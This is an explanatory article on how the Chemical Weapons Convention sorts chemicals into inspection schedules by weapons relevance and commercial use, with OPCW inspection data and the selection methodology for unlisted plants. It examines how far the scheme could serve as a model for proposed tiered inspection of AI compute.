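# Weighing danger against commercial use when sorting AI compute into inspection tiers

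## What are the chemical schedules, and why do people compare AI chips with chemicals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to international inspection. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, with the strictest reporting and inspection duties on the first and the lightest on the third. A chemical's schedule depends on both how close it is to a weapon and how large its legitimate trade is. Some AI governance researchers have proposed the Convention as a model for regulating the chips that train and run AI systems. No AI treaty of this kind exists, and no state has agreed to sort chips or data centres into such tiers.

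### The treaty and its inspectors

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they hold, along with the plants that made them, and enforce the ban on people and companies within their jurisdiction, according to the OPCW's overview of the treaty, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

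The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, carries out the inspections. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,300 tonnes of agent. That total excludes undeclared weapons. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that the bombs belonged to a stock the Assad government had never disclosed.

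The treaty places lighter demands on ordinary chemical companies. Article VI, headed *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, gives members the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and requires the OPCW to avoid undue intrusion into that work. In return, each government sends the OPCW an annual declaration listing which sites handled the relevant chemicals and on what scale. Governments collect this information from industry. American companies report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which passes their figures on as part of the national declaration.

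A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site to check that the declaration is complete and accurate. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as "cooperative events" in which inspectors do not act like police investigators. They check that the quantities match the paperwork and that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for companies, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). At sites handling Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals, they also check that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. A routine visit does not imply that the firm is under suspicion. Suspicions are handled through challenge inspections, which any member may demand at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*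 (2025), nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection.

### Three lists that do not define a weapon

Schedule 1 covers known warfare agents, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, and their immediate precursors (chemicals used to make them). These have almost no use outside weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some industrial use but could also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. One example is thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is also a starting material for sulfur mustard. Schedule 3 covers chemicals in large-scale commerce that either have been used as weapons or help to make them. Phosgene, for example, killed many people in the First World War and is now used to make pesticides and pharmaceuticals.

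The treaty's ban rests on the general purpose criterion, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone holds it for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it appears on a schedule. Article II, as published by the OPCW, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, and exempts them only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, domestic riot control, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a commentary on the treaty, points out that this rule makes prohibition the default.

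Chlorine appears on no schedule, and industry uses it all over the world, but attackers have recently used it as a weapon. Under the rule, a water treatment works may lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine, but that cylinder becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to gas people with it. The rule also covers quantities, so a laboratory that holds tonnes of a poison for research that consumes grams would struggle to show that its stock fits its stated purpose. The rule permits some uses of Schedule 1 chemicals too, so hospitals may lawfully treat certain cancers with tiny doses of nitrogen mustard.

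The schedules therefore serve only to allocate inspection effort. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the part of the treaty that contains them, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" and that they identify chemicals for verification. Because the ban on chemical weapons doesn't depend on the schedules, negotiators can consider trade when sorting chemicals. If they put a chemical on a lighter list because industry needs it in bulk, they reduce the number of forms and visits, but using it as a weapon remains just as illegal. In a tier system without a general prohibition, anything in the lightest tier or outside the tiers would simply be allowed.

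### AI compute

"Compute" means the processing power that AI systems need. It comes from accelerators, which are chips built to do AI arithmetic quickly. The best known are the graphics processors, or GPUs, that Nvidia sells to data centres. One accelerator is rarely enough for a large job, so operators use fast cables and switches to link many of them into a cluster that can work on a single task.

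These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, software creates a model by going through enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model, which happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. A developer trains a model in a limited number of long runs and may then serve it to customers around the clock for months. Training and inference use the same sort of arithmetic and can use the same chips.

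The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures hardware speed.) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator of the same period, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. One H100 running constantly at top speed would need about 127 years to complete that training run. A thousand would need about 46 days, and longer in practice because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

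Data centres hold many models of chip, so proposals often count hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. H100-equivalents measure how much computing a site could do, and an inspector can in principle work out the figure by counting chips and reading their specifications. An inspector needs records of use to establish a FLOP total, which measures how much computing somebody actually did with the chips.

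### Why arms control proposals fix on compute

A treaty needs an object that inspectors can find and count. Most of the ingredients of AI are poor candidates. Training data, algorithms and finished models are all information, and anyone who obtains a copy can make another. Chips are physical goods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for choosing compute:

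- It is necessary. The amount that goes into training the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because large-scale development occupies big clusters in data centres.
- It is excludable, meaning that a state can withhold chips from a buyer in a way that it cannot withhold an idea.
- It is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or connected devices.
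- It is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and few firms have the resources to build frontier models.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argue that their draft treaty is practical for much the same reasons: the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the thousand chips in the example above would cost around $31 million, excluding the building and electricity, which is a routine expense for a large company but more than a hobbyist could afford.

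In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for pausing very large training runs. They concede that compute is only a proxy for risk, but they prefer it to tests of a model's abilities because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, and because a limit on compute can take effect before a dangerous model exists.

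The case has weaknesses, and some are growing. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP threshold catches less and less of what it was meant to. Developers are also learning to spread training across distant sites with far slower connections between them. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller concludes that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it as a general capability would mean controlling all distributed computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Chipmaking may not stay concentrated either, and Ansari estimates that its concentration could stop giving governments enough leverage sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

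Spreading a training run over ten sites makes each site less conspicuous, but the run still needs roughly as many chips in total. This objection therefore weakens a search for giant data centres more than a register of who owns which chips. Algorithmic progress is a more serious objection because it lowers the number of chips needed to be a concern. Even so, inspectors still can't count data or software as they can chips, and compute remains the favoured target for inspection largely because there is no better one.

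### The comparison with chemicals

Nuclear arms control is the more familiar model for AI treaties, but researchers also use the chemical one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the CWC among the treaties that researchers have drawn on for agreements about military AI, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses the OPCW as a case study. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the comparison most directly. They argue that many precursors and chemical plants have legitimate civilian uses, as does the infrastructure behind advanced AI. They call the Convention's control of precursors "a strong analogy for compute governance" because it regulates the input when the harmful output is hard to catch. Their plan would borrow from the Convention by requiring declarations of data centres, a register of chips, on-site audits and challenge inspections.

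In this comparison, an accelerator is a kind of precursor and a dangerous model is the weapon. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the schedules as sorting substances by their potential for misuse, and Ansari describes them as sorting by level of risk. Both descriptions leave out commercial use, which ranges from "low or none" in Schedule 1 to "high" in Schedule 3 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary. This is the half of the test that is hard to apply to chips.

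These are all still proposals. Ansari, reviewing the field in April 2026, found international schemes for governing compute still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft does not exist. Governments also have not agreed on what an AI treaty would forbid, whereas the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention knew what they were banning before they decided how often to inspect pesticide plants.

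The Chemical Weapons Convention can keep its strictest tier for substances such as sarin because hardly anyone has a peaceful reason to make them, so the heavy supervision falls on very few sites. AI hardware has no obvious equivalent. An accelerator that helps train a dangerous model is the same product that answers customers' questions for an online shop, and it can do both in the same week. Strict rules for that accelerator would therefore also burden the shop, while rules light enough for the shop would also cover the developer of the dangerous model.

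Another difficulty with the precursor analogy is that chemical reactions use up their ingredients, while training does not use up chips. Thiodiglycol that has been made into mustard gas cannot also be made into ink, so an inspector who compares what entered a plant with what left it has some chance of noticing the gap. Training uses up only electricity and time, so after a forbidden run every chip is still in its rack and an inspector's count would match the declaration.

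## How does the Convention weigh danger against trade?

The Annex on Chemicals contains the schedules and guidelines for deciding which schedule, if any, a chemical belongs on. Each schedule has its own three or four criteria. The last concerns legitimate use, and the others concern danger. *Fundamental Provisions*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, lists the grounds for selection as toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial utility.

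The guidelines therefore combine weapons relevance, meaning how close a chemical is to what the treaty forbids, with commercial ubiquity, meaning how large and widespread its legitimate trade and use are.

### The wording of the guidelines

The table sets the three lists of criteria side by side, with the treaty's own words, as the OPCW publishes them, in quotation marks.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
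|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the treaty's purpose | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would" enable use as a weapon | "could" enable it | "might" enable it |
| History as a weapon | Somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as one | No such criterion | Somebody has produced, stockpiled or used it as one |
| Role as an ingredient | Goes into the last stage of making a Schedule 1 agent | Goes into one of the final reactions, or is otherwise important | Important in making a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
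| Legitimate use | "little or no use" | "not produced in large commercial quantities" | "may be produced in large commercial quantities" |

Much of the difference between the schedules' criteria for danger lies in single words that the guidelines don't define. A chemist can measure how toxic a substance is, but no measurement settles whether it "could" or only "might" make a weapon, because that also depends on factors such as how well it keeps in storage and how easily it spreads.

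Negotiators tried to define toxicity classes by number, but the final guidelines contain no toxicity figure. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces the draft treaty as of August 1989. That draft defined a "super-toxic lethal" chemical partly by its median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of those exposed. The limit was 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, injected under the skin. A footnote added that the figures might need slight changes so that sulfur mustard would fall in the top class. The drafters had already decided that mustard belonged there and were willing to adjust the number to fit.

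A precursor's danger depends mostly on how close it is to the end of the manufacturing process. A Schedule 1 precursor is one step away from a warfare agent, while a Schedule 3 precursor may be further back, used to make another precursor. Under a criterion unique to Schedule 1, a chemical can also qualify because its structure closely resembles that of a listed agent and it probably behaves in the same way. Many Schedule 1 entries therefore cover whole families of compounds. The first entry, for example, includes the nerve agents sarin and soman.

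A chemical's history as a weapon counts towards a place on Schedule 1 and, in almost the same words, towards a place on Schedule 3, but the guidelines for Schedule 2 do not mention it. That history alone therefore can't show whether a chemical belongs on Schedule 1, the strictest list, or Schedule 3, the most lenient.

Large-scale production counts against putting a chemical on Schedule 2. For Schedule 3, the criterion is that a chemical "may be produced in large commercial quantities". Taken literally, this excludes nothing, so it is better read as allowing a chemical to be listed even if it is produced and traded in bulk.

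The guidelines give no formula for combining these criteria. The criteria "shall be taken into account", but the text assigns them no weights, does not require a chemical to meet all of them, and puts no figure on "large". The 1989 draft was stricter, allowing a toxic chemical on Schedule 3 only if industry both made it in large commercial quantities and it either had been stockpiled as a weapon or had properties resembling those of known weapons. A footnote in that draft recorded that a numerical threshold for "large" needed further discussion.

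### Real chemicals on a grid

Bernauer summarised the emerging system in a table that rated each schedule on risk and civil use. Schedule 1 chemicals had "very high" risk and little or no civil use. The main part of Schedule 2 had "high" risk and "small to large" civil use, and Schedule 3 had "moderate" risk and "large to very large" civil use. Civil use generally rises as risk falls, but the ranges for Schedules 2 and 3 overlap at "large", which suggests that more dangerous chemicals do not always have less civil use.

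The grid below plots danger against commercial use to show which cases are hard to classify. It is reconstructed from the Convention's guidelines and is not part of the treaty.

| | Little or no legitimate use | Some trade | Large trade | Enormous trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic enough to serve as a weapon itself | Sarin: Schedule 1 | | Phosgene: Schedule 3 | Chlorine: no schedule |
| Precursor of a weapon agent | Chlorosarin: Schedule 1 | Thiodiglycol: Schedule 2 | Triethanolamine: Schedule 3 | |

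The chemicals in the left-hand column are the easy cases. Like sarin itself, its precursor chlorosarin has almost no market. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), an illustrated guide for diplomats, lists chlorosarin's peaceful use in manufacturing as "nothing", and does the same for the other three Schedule 1 precursors. Their danger and their lack of commercial use both support strict control, which costs industry almost nothing.

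Thiodiglycol and triethanolamine are a more useful comparison because their roles are so alike. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of sulfur mustard and triethanolamine of the nitrogen mustard HN3, both of which are on Schedule 1. Thiodiglycol is used in dyes, plastics and inks, while triethanolamine is used in personal care, home maintenance and car products found in most homes. The two precursors are on different schedules, and the difference in their markets is the most obvious reason.

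Even so, thiodiglycol was a borderline case. Bernauer names it as an example of a precursor that civilian industry makes and uses "in considerable quantities", and a footnote to the 1989 draft records a view that it belonged on Schedule 3. The guidelines gave no figure for "large", so they could have supported either schedule. Thiodiglycol stayed on Schedule 2, presumably because of its importance for making mustard.

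Phosgene is the key case because it shows that proven use in war does not by itself put a chemical on the Convention's top list. Phosgene has killed in war, but it is in Schedule 3, along with three other toxic chemicals that have served as weapons: hydrogen cyanide, cyanogen chloride and chloropicrin. A chart in the OPCW's guide ranks the schedules by peaceful production and by the number of reaction steps to a weapon. Phosgene does not fit the ranking by steps because it can be used as a weapon without further reaction. Industry needs it for foams, coatings, plastics and medicines.

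Trade probably doesn't fully explain why phosgene is controlled less strictly than sarin, because phosgene is also much less toxic. But the 1989 draft suggests that trade mattered considerably. Its guidelines for Schedule 1 included "other chemicals which have been stockpiled as chemical weapons", with no minimum toxicity, while those for Schedule 3 covered stockpiled chemicals that industry made in large commercial quantities. A former weapon could therefore qualify for either list, and the size of its market was the main reason to place it on Schedule 3, the less strict one.

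### Why chlorine is on no list

Chlorine is not on the Convention's schedules, although it has a longer history as a weapon than most chemicals that are. On a literal reading, it meets two of the criteria for Schedule 3, since people have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in bulk. Its chemistry does not explain the omission either. UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a hazard profile from the UN's disaster risk office, classes chlorine as a choking agent along with phosgene, which is scheduled. Choking agents injure the lungs until the victim in effect drowns.

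The Trench gives two reasons for leaving chlorine out. The world produces, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, too much for any inspection scheme to handle. And in the late 1980s and early 1990s, none of the negotiators believed that anyone would choose chlorine as a weapon again. This is a specialist's account from 2018, not a document from the talks, but the draft lists of 1989 are consistent with it. Their footnotes record proposals to add various substances, including the tear gases CS and CR, but not chlorine.

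It is hard to say whether chlorine was left off the schedules more because negotiators did not expect attacks with it or because it is so widely used. Had they expected attacks, they might have imposed some token duty on its producers. They might equally have decided that a list covering every large waterworks was useless. Either way, widespread commercial use can do more than move a chemical to a lower schedule. Past some undefined point, it can keep the chemical off the lists altogether, leaving only the general prohibition on using it as a weapon.

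### Why negotiators gave weight to trade

The schedules began as a ranking by risk. In 1985 Sweden proposed the basic scheme, which sorted chemicals into three groups by how far they had been, or might be, used as weapons. By the end of 1989, according to Bernauer, negotiators were also asking how putting a chemical on a given schedule would affect peaceful industry. Three concerns prompted that question.

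Companies feared that inspectors checking what a plant made might also learn its production plans, process designs and customers' names. In a business that depends on research, a leak to a competitor could be very expensive. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of American chemical manufacturing, came out in favour of the treaty in October 1987. It also pressed Washington to protect confidential information, opposed any expansion of the planned inspections, and said that a foolproof routine system was not feasible. Governments wanted the industry's support, partly because national parliaments would have to approve the treaty. Some delegations, including Sweden's, thought that people were exaggerating the confidentiality problem and that inspectors could simply ask for less information.

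This resistance helped defeat a proposed fourth schedule, also from 1985, which would have listed highly toxic chemicals that nobody yet used as weapons but somebody might in future. The proposal came close to sorting by danger alone. Plants able to handle such chemicals safely could also switch quickly to making warfare agents, and supporters hoped the list would reveal where those plants were. But many of the chemicals appeared in small amounts in pharmaceutical research, where commercial secrets are most valuable. Perhaps thousands of chemicals qualified, some with no precisely known toxicity. Western industry objected, and in 1989 negotiators replaced the fourth schedule with a tentative subdivision of Schedule 2 that contained one chemical.

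The future inspectorate would also have limited staff and money. Bernauer argues that applying the same procedures to every relevant chemical would waste resources and might be impossible. Even a key precursor, he writes, might have to go on Schedule 3 if industry made enormous quantities of it, because putting it on Schedule 2 would strain the inspectorate or interfere too much with peaceful work. He therefore concludes that the guidelines could not rest on abstract criteria such as toxicity alone. Negotiators needed production figures, and several governments supplied theirs during the talks.

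The same reasoning could place related chemicals in different schedules. Three Schedule 2 entries in the 1989 draft each covered a group of related precursors, including some for the nerve agent VX. Footnotes suggested limiting the entries to the VX precursors and moving the other chemicals in each group to Schedule 3 "in view of the scale of the commercial production".

States also wanted to protect commerce for its own sake. Many developing countries saw controls on chemicals as a way for rich states to hold back their industries. In August 1989 the Group of 21, a bloc of mostly non-aligned states at the talks, declared that it opposed any measure that might hamper the growth of the chemical industry or the transfer of technology for peaceful purposes. This view influenced the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), in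 which the chairman of the talks explained his compromises, points to new language in the preamble on promoting free trade in chemicals. The chairman also deleted "as far as possible" from earlier wording that said members should avoid hampering one another's economic development, to make the commitment firmer. He described the inspection system for industry as a balance between building confidence, keeping administration simple and not interfering with legitimate business.

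The final lists came from bargaining as much as from applying criteria. In 1992 some delegations wanted to remove six chemicals from Schedule 3. Others thought that two of the six, both precursors of nitrogen mustards, were risky enough for Schedule 2. The chairman kept the nitrogen mustard precursors on Schedule 3 and deleted three chemicals that negotiators had already exempted from Schedule 2. He asked delegations to judge the result together with another concession, under which companies that only consumed Schedule 3 chemicals would not have to declare them. These lighter duties could reassure governments that thought the list was too long.

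### Does the size of a market say anything about harm?

A serious objection to weighing danger against trade is that a hostile government can do the same harm with a tonne of phosgene whether the world makes ten tonnes a year or ten million. If anything, a large market adds to the danger, because it gives a weapon-maker more suppliers to choose from and more legitimate trade to hide its purchases in.

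During the dispute over the fourth schedule, Italy argued that a chemical's toxicity, the quantity produced and the capacity to produce it were all weakly related to its use in weapons. It said the relevant criteria were evidence of weapons work and practical properties such as low cost and ease of manufacture. Italy made this argument to resist a longer list of toxic chemicals, not to defend a stricter Schedule 3. But if high output is poor evidence that a chemical is a weapon, it is also poor evidence that the chemical is harmless.

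A rough calculation shows how much can be hidden in a large market. For one of its proposals, France assumed that a state other than the two superpowers would need about 1,000 tons of toxic agent to sustain chemical retaliation for three days. The same quantity of chlorine, used here only for scale, would be about one part in 55,000 of annual world output. If officials could account for 99% of that output, the remaining 1% would still be more than 500 times that quantity. Bernauer reports that some delegations feared declarations alone would not be enough to detect the diversion of militarily significant amounts of Schedule 3 chemicals.

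The trade criterion mainly measures the burden of controlling a chemical, not the harm it could do. When a chemical is widely used, inspectors have more plants to visit, more firms have secrets to protect, and there are more shipments to record, but the chance of catching a violator does not rise in proportion.

The extent of a chemical's commercial use also affects how much an inspector or a customs officer can learn from an ordinary transaction. This point is an inference from the guidelines; neither Bernauer nor the chairman's note makes it. When a chemical has no peaceful use, a single order for it is close to proof of bad intent, whereas an order for triethanolamine most likely comes from a soap maker. Suppose a chemical has ten buyers worldwide, one of whom is building a weapon, and a visit always exposes the culprit. Visiting all ten will find the weapon-maker. If there are 10,000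 buyers and still only one weapon-maker, ten visits chosen at random have a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The potential harm is the same, but the same inspection effort gives far less protection.

That is a good argument for using scarce visits elsewhere, but a weaker one for doing nothing. In 1989, several governments wanted more than paperwork for Schedule 3. Australia suggested spot checks on the declared figures, and West Germany suggested brief visits to randomly chosen chemical plants. The final treaty allows some inspections of Schedule 3 plants above thresholds that the chairman placed towards the high end of the figures under discussion.

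Under this criterion, the case for controlling a chemical can change with its market even though its toxicity stays the same. If ink makers replaced thiodiglycol with another solvent, its legitimate trade would shrink, each remaining order would look more suspicious, and the case for stricter control would grow, although the chemical would be no more useful for making mustard gas. A fast-growing new use would weaken that case. Members can revise the schedules, and they added new nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, but the guidelines set no level of sales that requires a review.

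## What does each schedule demand, and does the lightest one work?

Parts VI, VII and VIII of the Convention's *Verification Annex* set out the duties for Schedules 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the table below summarises them. In a facility agreement, the OPCW and the host government settle in advance how inspectors will work at a particular site.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
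| Who must declare | Approved production facilities | Sites that produce, process or consume the chemical | Sites that produce the chemical |
| Declaration threshold | None at a country's main facility; 100 g a year at other sites working for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
| Inspection threshold | Same as for declaration | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
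| Notice before a visit | Part VI sets none | At least 48 hours | At least 120 hours |
| Annual limit on inspections | Part VI sets none; frequency depends on risk | Two per site | Two per site, plus a national cap shared with unlisted chemical plants |
| Longest visit, unless both sides agree to extend it | Part VI sets none | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement | Compulsory | Compulsory unless the OPCW and the government agree to do without | Only if the government asks for one |
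| Trade | Members only, with 30 days' notice to the OPCW and no resale to a third country | Members only | Non-members too, if their government certifies the end use |

Schedule 1 also limits each country to holding one tonne of the listed chemicals in total and acquiring one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. A government that wants to open such a facility must send the OPCW a detailed technical description 180 days before work begins.

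Schedule 2 has three thresholds because some of its chemicals are much more dangerous than others. The threshold is 1 kg for the incapacitating agent BZ, 100 kg for the other toxic chemicals on the list, and 1 tonne for precursors such as thiodiglycol. Each figure is one-tenth of the quantity at which the OPCW may inspect, according to the UK government's guidance for companies, *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025).

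Inspectors' powers also shrink from one schedule to the next. At a Schedule 2 site, the company must show inspectors the records they need to rule out diversion, and inspectors must take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors may take samples, but they see records only if the host government agrees that the records would help. The government also has a say in how much of the site they see beyond the declared plant.

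Schedule 2 declarations are also more detailed. A Schedule 2 site reports its production capacity and how much it made, used, imported and exported. A Schedule 3 site reports its output only in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a plant that made 300 tonnes one year and 900 tonnes the next would report the same band both years.

### Producers, users and dilute mixtures

The most important relief for industry may be that only producers must declare under Schedule 3, as the table's first row shows. Under Schedule 2, a site must declare if it produces, processes or consumes more than the threshold quantity. In the treaty, processing means handling a chemical physically, for example by mixing it into ink, and consuming means converting it into another chemical.

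An ink maker that uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore file a declaration, while a cosmetics company can buy 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine without filing anything with the OPCW. Governments do report how much of each Schedule 3 chemical their country produced, imported and exported, and which countries it traded with. From these national totals, the OPCW can see that 5,000 tonnes entered a country, but not which company received them.

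This concession from the 1992 talks makes sense as a way to save effort, because a bulk chemical usually has far fewer makers than buyers. But turning a precursor into a weapon agent is a form of consumption, so the rule leaves out the activity that matters most for a precursor. The omission matters less for phosgene, which can be used as a weapon without further reaction.

Trade figures show how much the lighter rules leave out. The OPCW's report on carrying out the Convention in 2024 (OPCW, 2025) put international trade in Schedule 2 chemicals in 2023 at about 9,300 tonnes, involving 59 member states, and trade in Schedule 3 chemicals at about 569,000 tonnes, involving 124. Schedule 3 trade was about 61 times larger by weight, yet governments declared fewer Schedule 3 sites (400) than Schedule 2 sites (457). Schedule 3's higher threshold and producer-only rule both contribute to this, but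 the published totals do not separate their effects.

Sites also generally don't have to declare mixtures that contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. This exemption doesn't apply if the chemical is easy enough to recover, and the total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. The treaty gives no percentage and leaves the details to guidelines that member states must approve.

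The mixture rule is more closely tied to danger than the producer rule. A tanker of nearly pure triethanolamine and a warehouse of hand cream might contain the same weight of the precursor, but a weapon-maker would have to extract it from the cream first. The producer rule, by contrast, exempts buyers of the pure chemical no matter how much they buy.

National authorities can ask for more than the treaty does. Under the UK government's *Annual Anticipated Declaration* (2025), a British site that expects no declarable activity in the coming year must state categorically that it does not intend to exceed the Schedule 3 threshold. Such a statement is easy for a company to make, and if the site later exceeds the threshold without declaring it, the company will have made a false declaration as well as failed to make a required one.

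### How often inspectors come

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and 200 in 2025. The table shows site counts at the end of 2024 and inspections for both years. The 2025 inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The last column divides the number of sites open to inspection by the number of inspections in 2024.

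| | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average years between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 49 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 10 | 37 |
| Unlisted organic chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 130 | 32 |

With ten Schedule 3 inspections a year, a site can expect one about every 37 years, which is longer than the treaty has been in force. OPCW inspectors may visit some sites more often than that, because those sites also contain plants that fall under other inspection rules. The selection system counts such a visit as an inspection, which makes the site less likely to be picked again.

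A Schedule 3 visit is also short. The ten visits in 2024 took 98 inspector-days in all, about 4% of the total for industry. That is about 10 inspector-days per visit, compared with an average of 18 for a Schedule 2 visit.

Schedule 3 is light in practice because the OPCW seldom uses its right to visit sites. The inspection threshold contributes very little. It exempts only 26 of the 400 declared Schedule 3 sites from visits, whereas the Schedule 2 threshold exempts half of the declared sites.

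Schedule 3 sites receive slightly fewer visits, relative to their number, than plants that make no scheduled chemicals. This may be because many of the unscheduled plants are versatile. The UK government's *OPCW Inspection Guidance* (2016) explains that their flexible production capabilities make them relevant to the treaty. A plant that makes many organic compounds in batches could switch to making a nerve agent more easily than a plant built to produce one bulk chemical.

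A national cap also limits visits in countries with large industries. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 and unlisted plants may together receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites could therefore receive four visits, or one for every five sites. The maximum applies from 340 sites, so a country with 1,000 could receive only one visit for every 50. The cap spares large chemical industries a heavy burden, but it also makes each plant least likely to be inspected in the countries with the most plants.

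The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020, when the pandemic began, and has not fully recovered. In a November 2025 budget decision, member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

India objected to the lower number. In its budget statement, *Agenda Item 13*, India called 241 inspections the established practice and said returning to that level should count as a restoration, not an increase. It suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* also welcomed the planned return to 241.

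Going back to 241 inspections a year would make little difference to the lightest schedule. If Schedule 3 sites kept their 5% share, they would receive about 12 inspections a year, and the average time between inspections of a site would fall from 37 years to 31.

In March 2026, the OPCW's Director-General warned that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make even the year's approved inspection plan unachievable. The organisation's finances then worsened, and in November *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share.

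### How the OPCW chooses among unlisted plants

The unlisted plants are a useful case for designing inspection tiers because the OPCW has tried to rank thousands of ordinary commercial sites by danger. Under the Convention's *Verification Annex Part IX*, governments must report sites that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. They must also report plants that made more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical if it contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

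Part IX requires the OPCW to choose sites at random, with weights for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. It estimates a site's relevance with a formula called the A15 score, which the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes. The score multiplies five factors together:

- the number of relevant plants on the site
- the site's annual output
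- whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (7 if so, 1 if not)
- the type of product (1, 3 or 7)
- the time since the last inspection, which lowers the score of a site that inspectors have visited within ten years.

The output factor is 3 for sites that make between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 for both smaller and larger ones. The OPCW's note does not explain why the factor drops for the largest sites, but a very large plant is likely to run one process continuously and would be hard to convert. The scale of production counts here as evidence about danger itself, whereas in the schedules it mostly reflects the burden of control.

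The OPCW then sorts the sites it has not yet inspected into three pools. It divides each country's sites into thirds by score and combines the top thirds from all countries into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. The 2011 plan was to draw 85% of first inspections from pool A, 10% from pool B and 5% from pool C. The small shares for B and C meant that operators of low-scoring plants could not rule out a visit. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into a separate pool for repeat inspections.

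The pools steer visits towards the more relevant sites. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the median score in the selection for 2022 was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of all inspectable sites and 40% of planned inspections. That was below the 54% of inspections the OPCW had expected in 2011, but it concluded that the method was meeting its goals.

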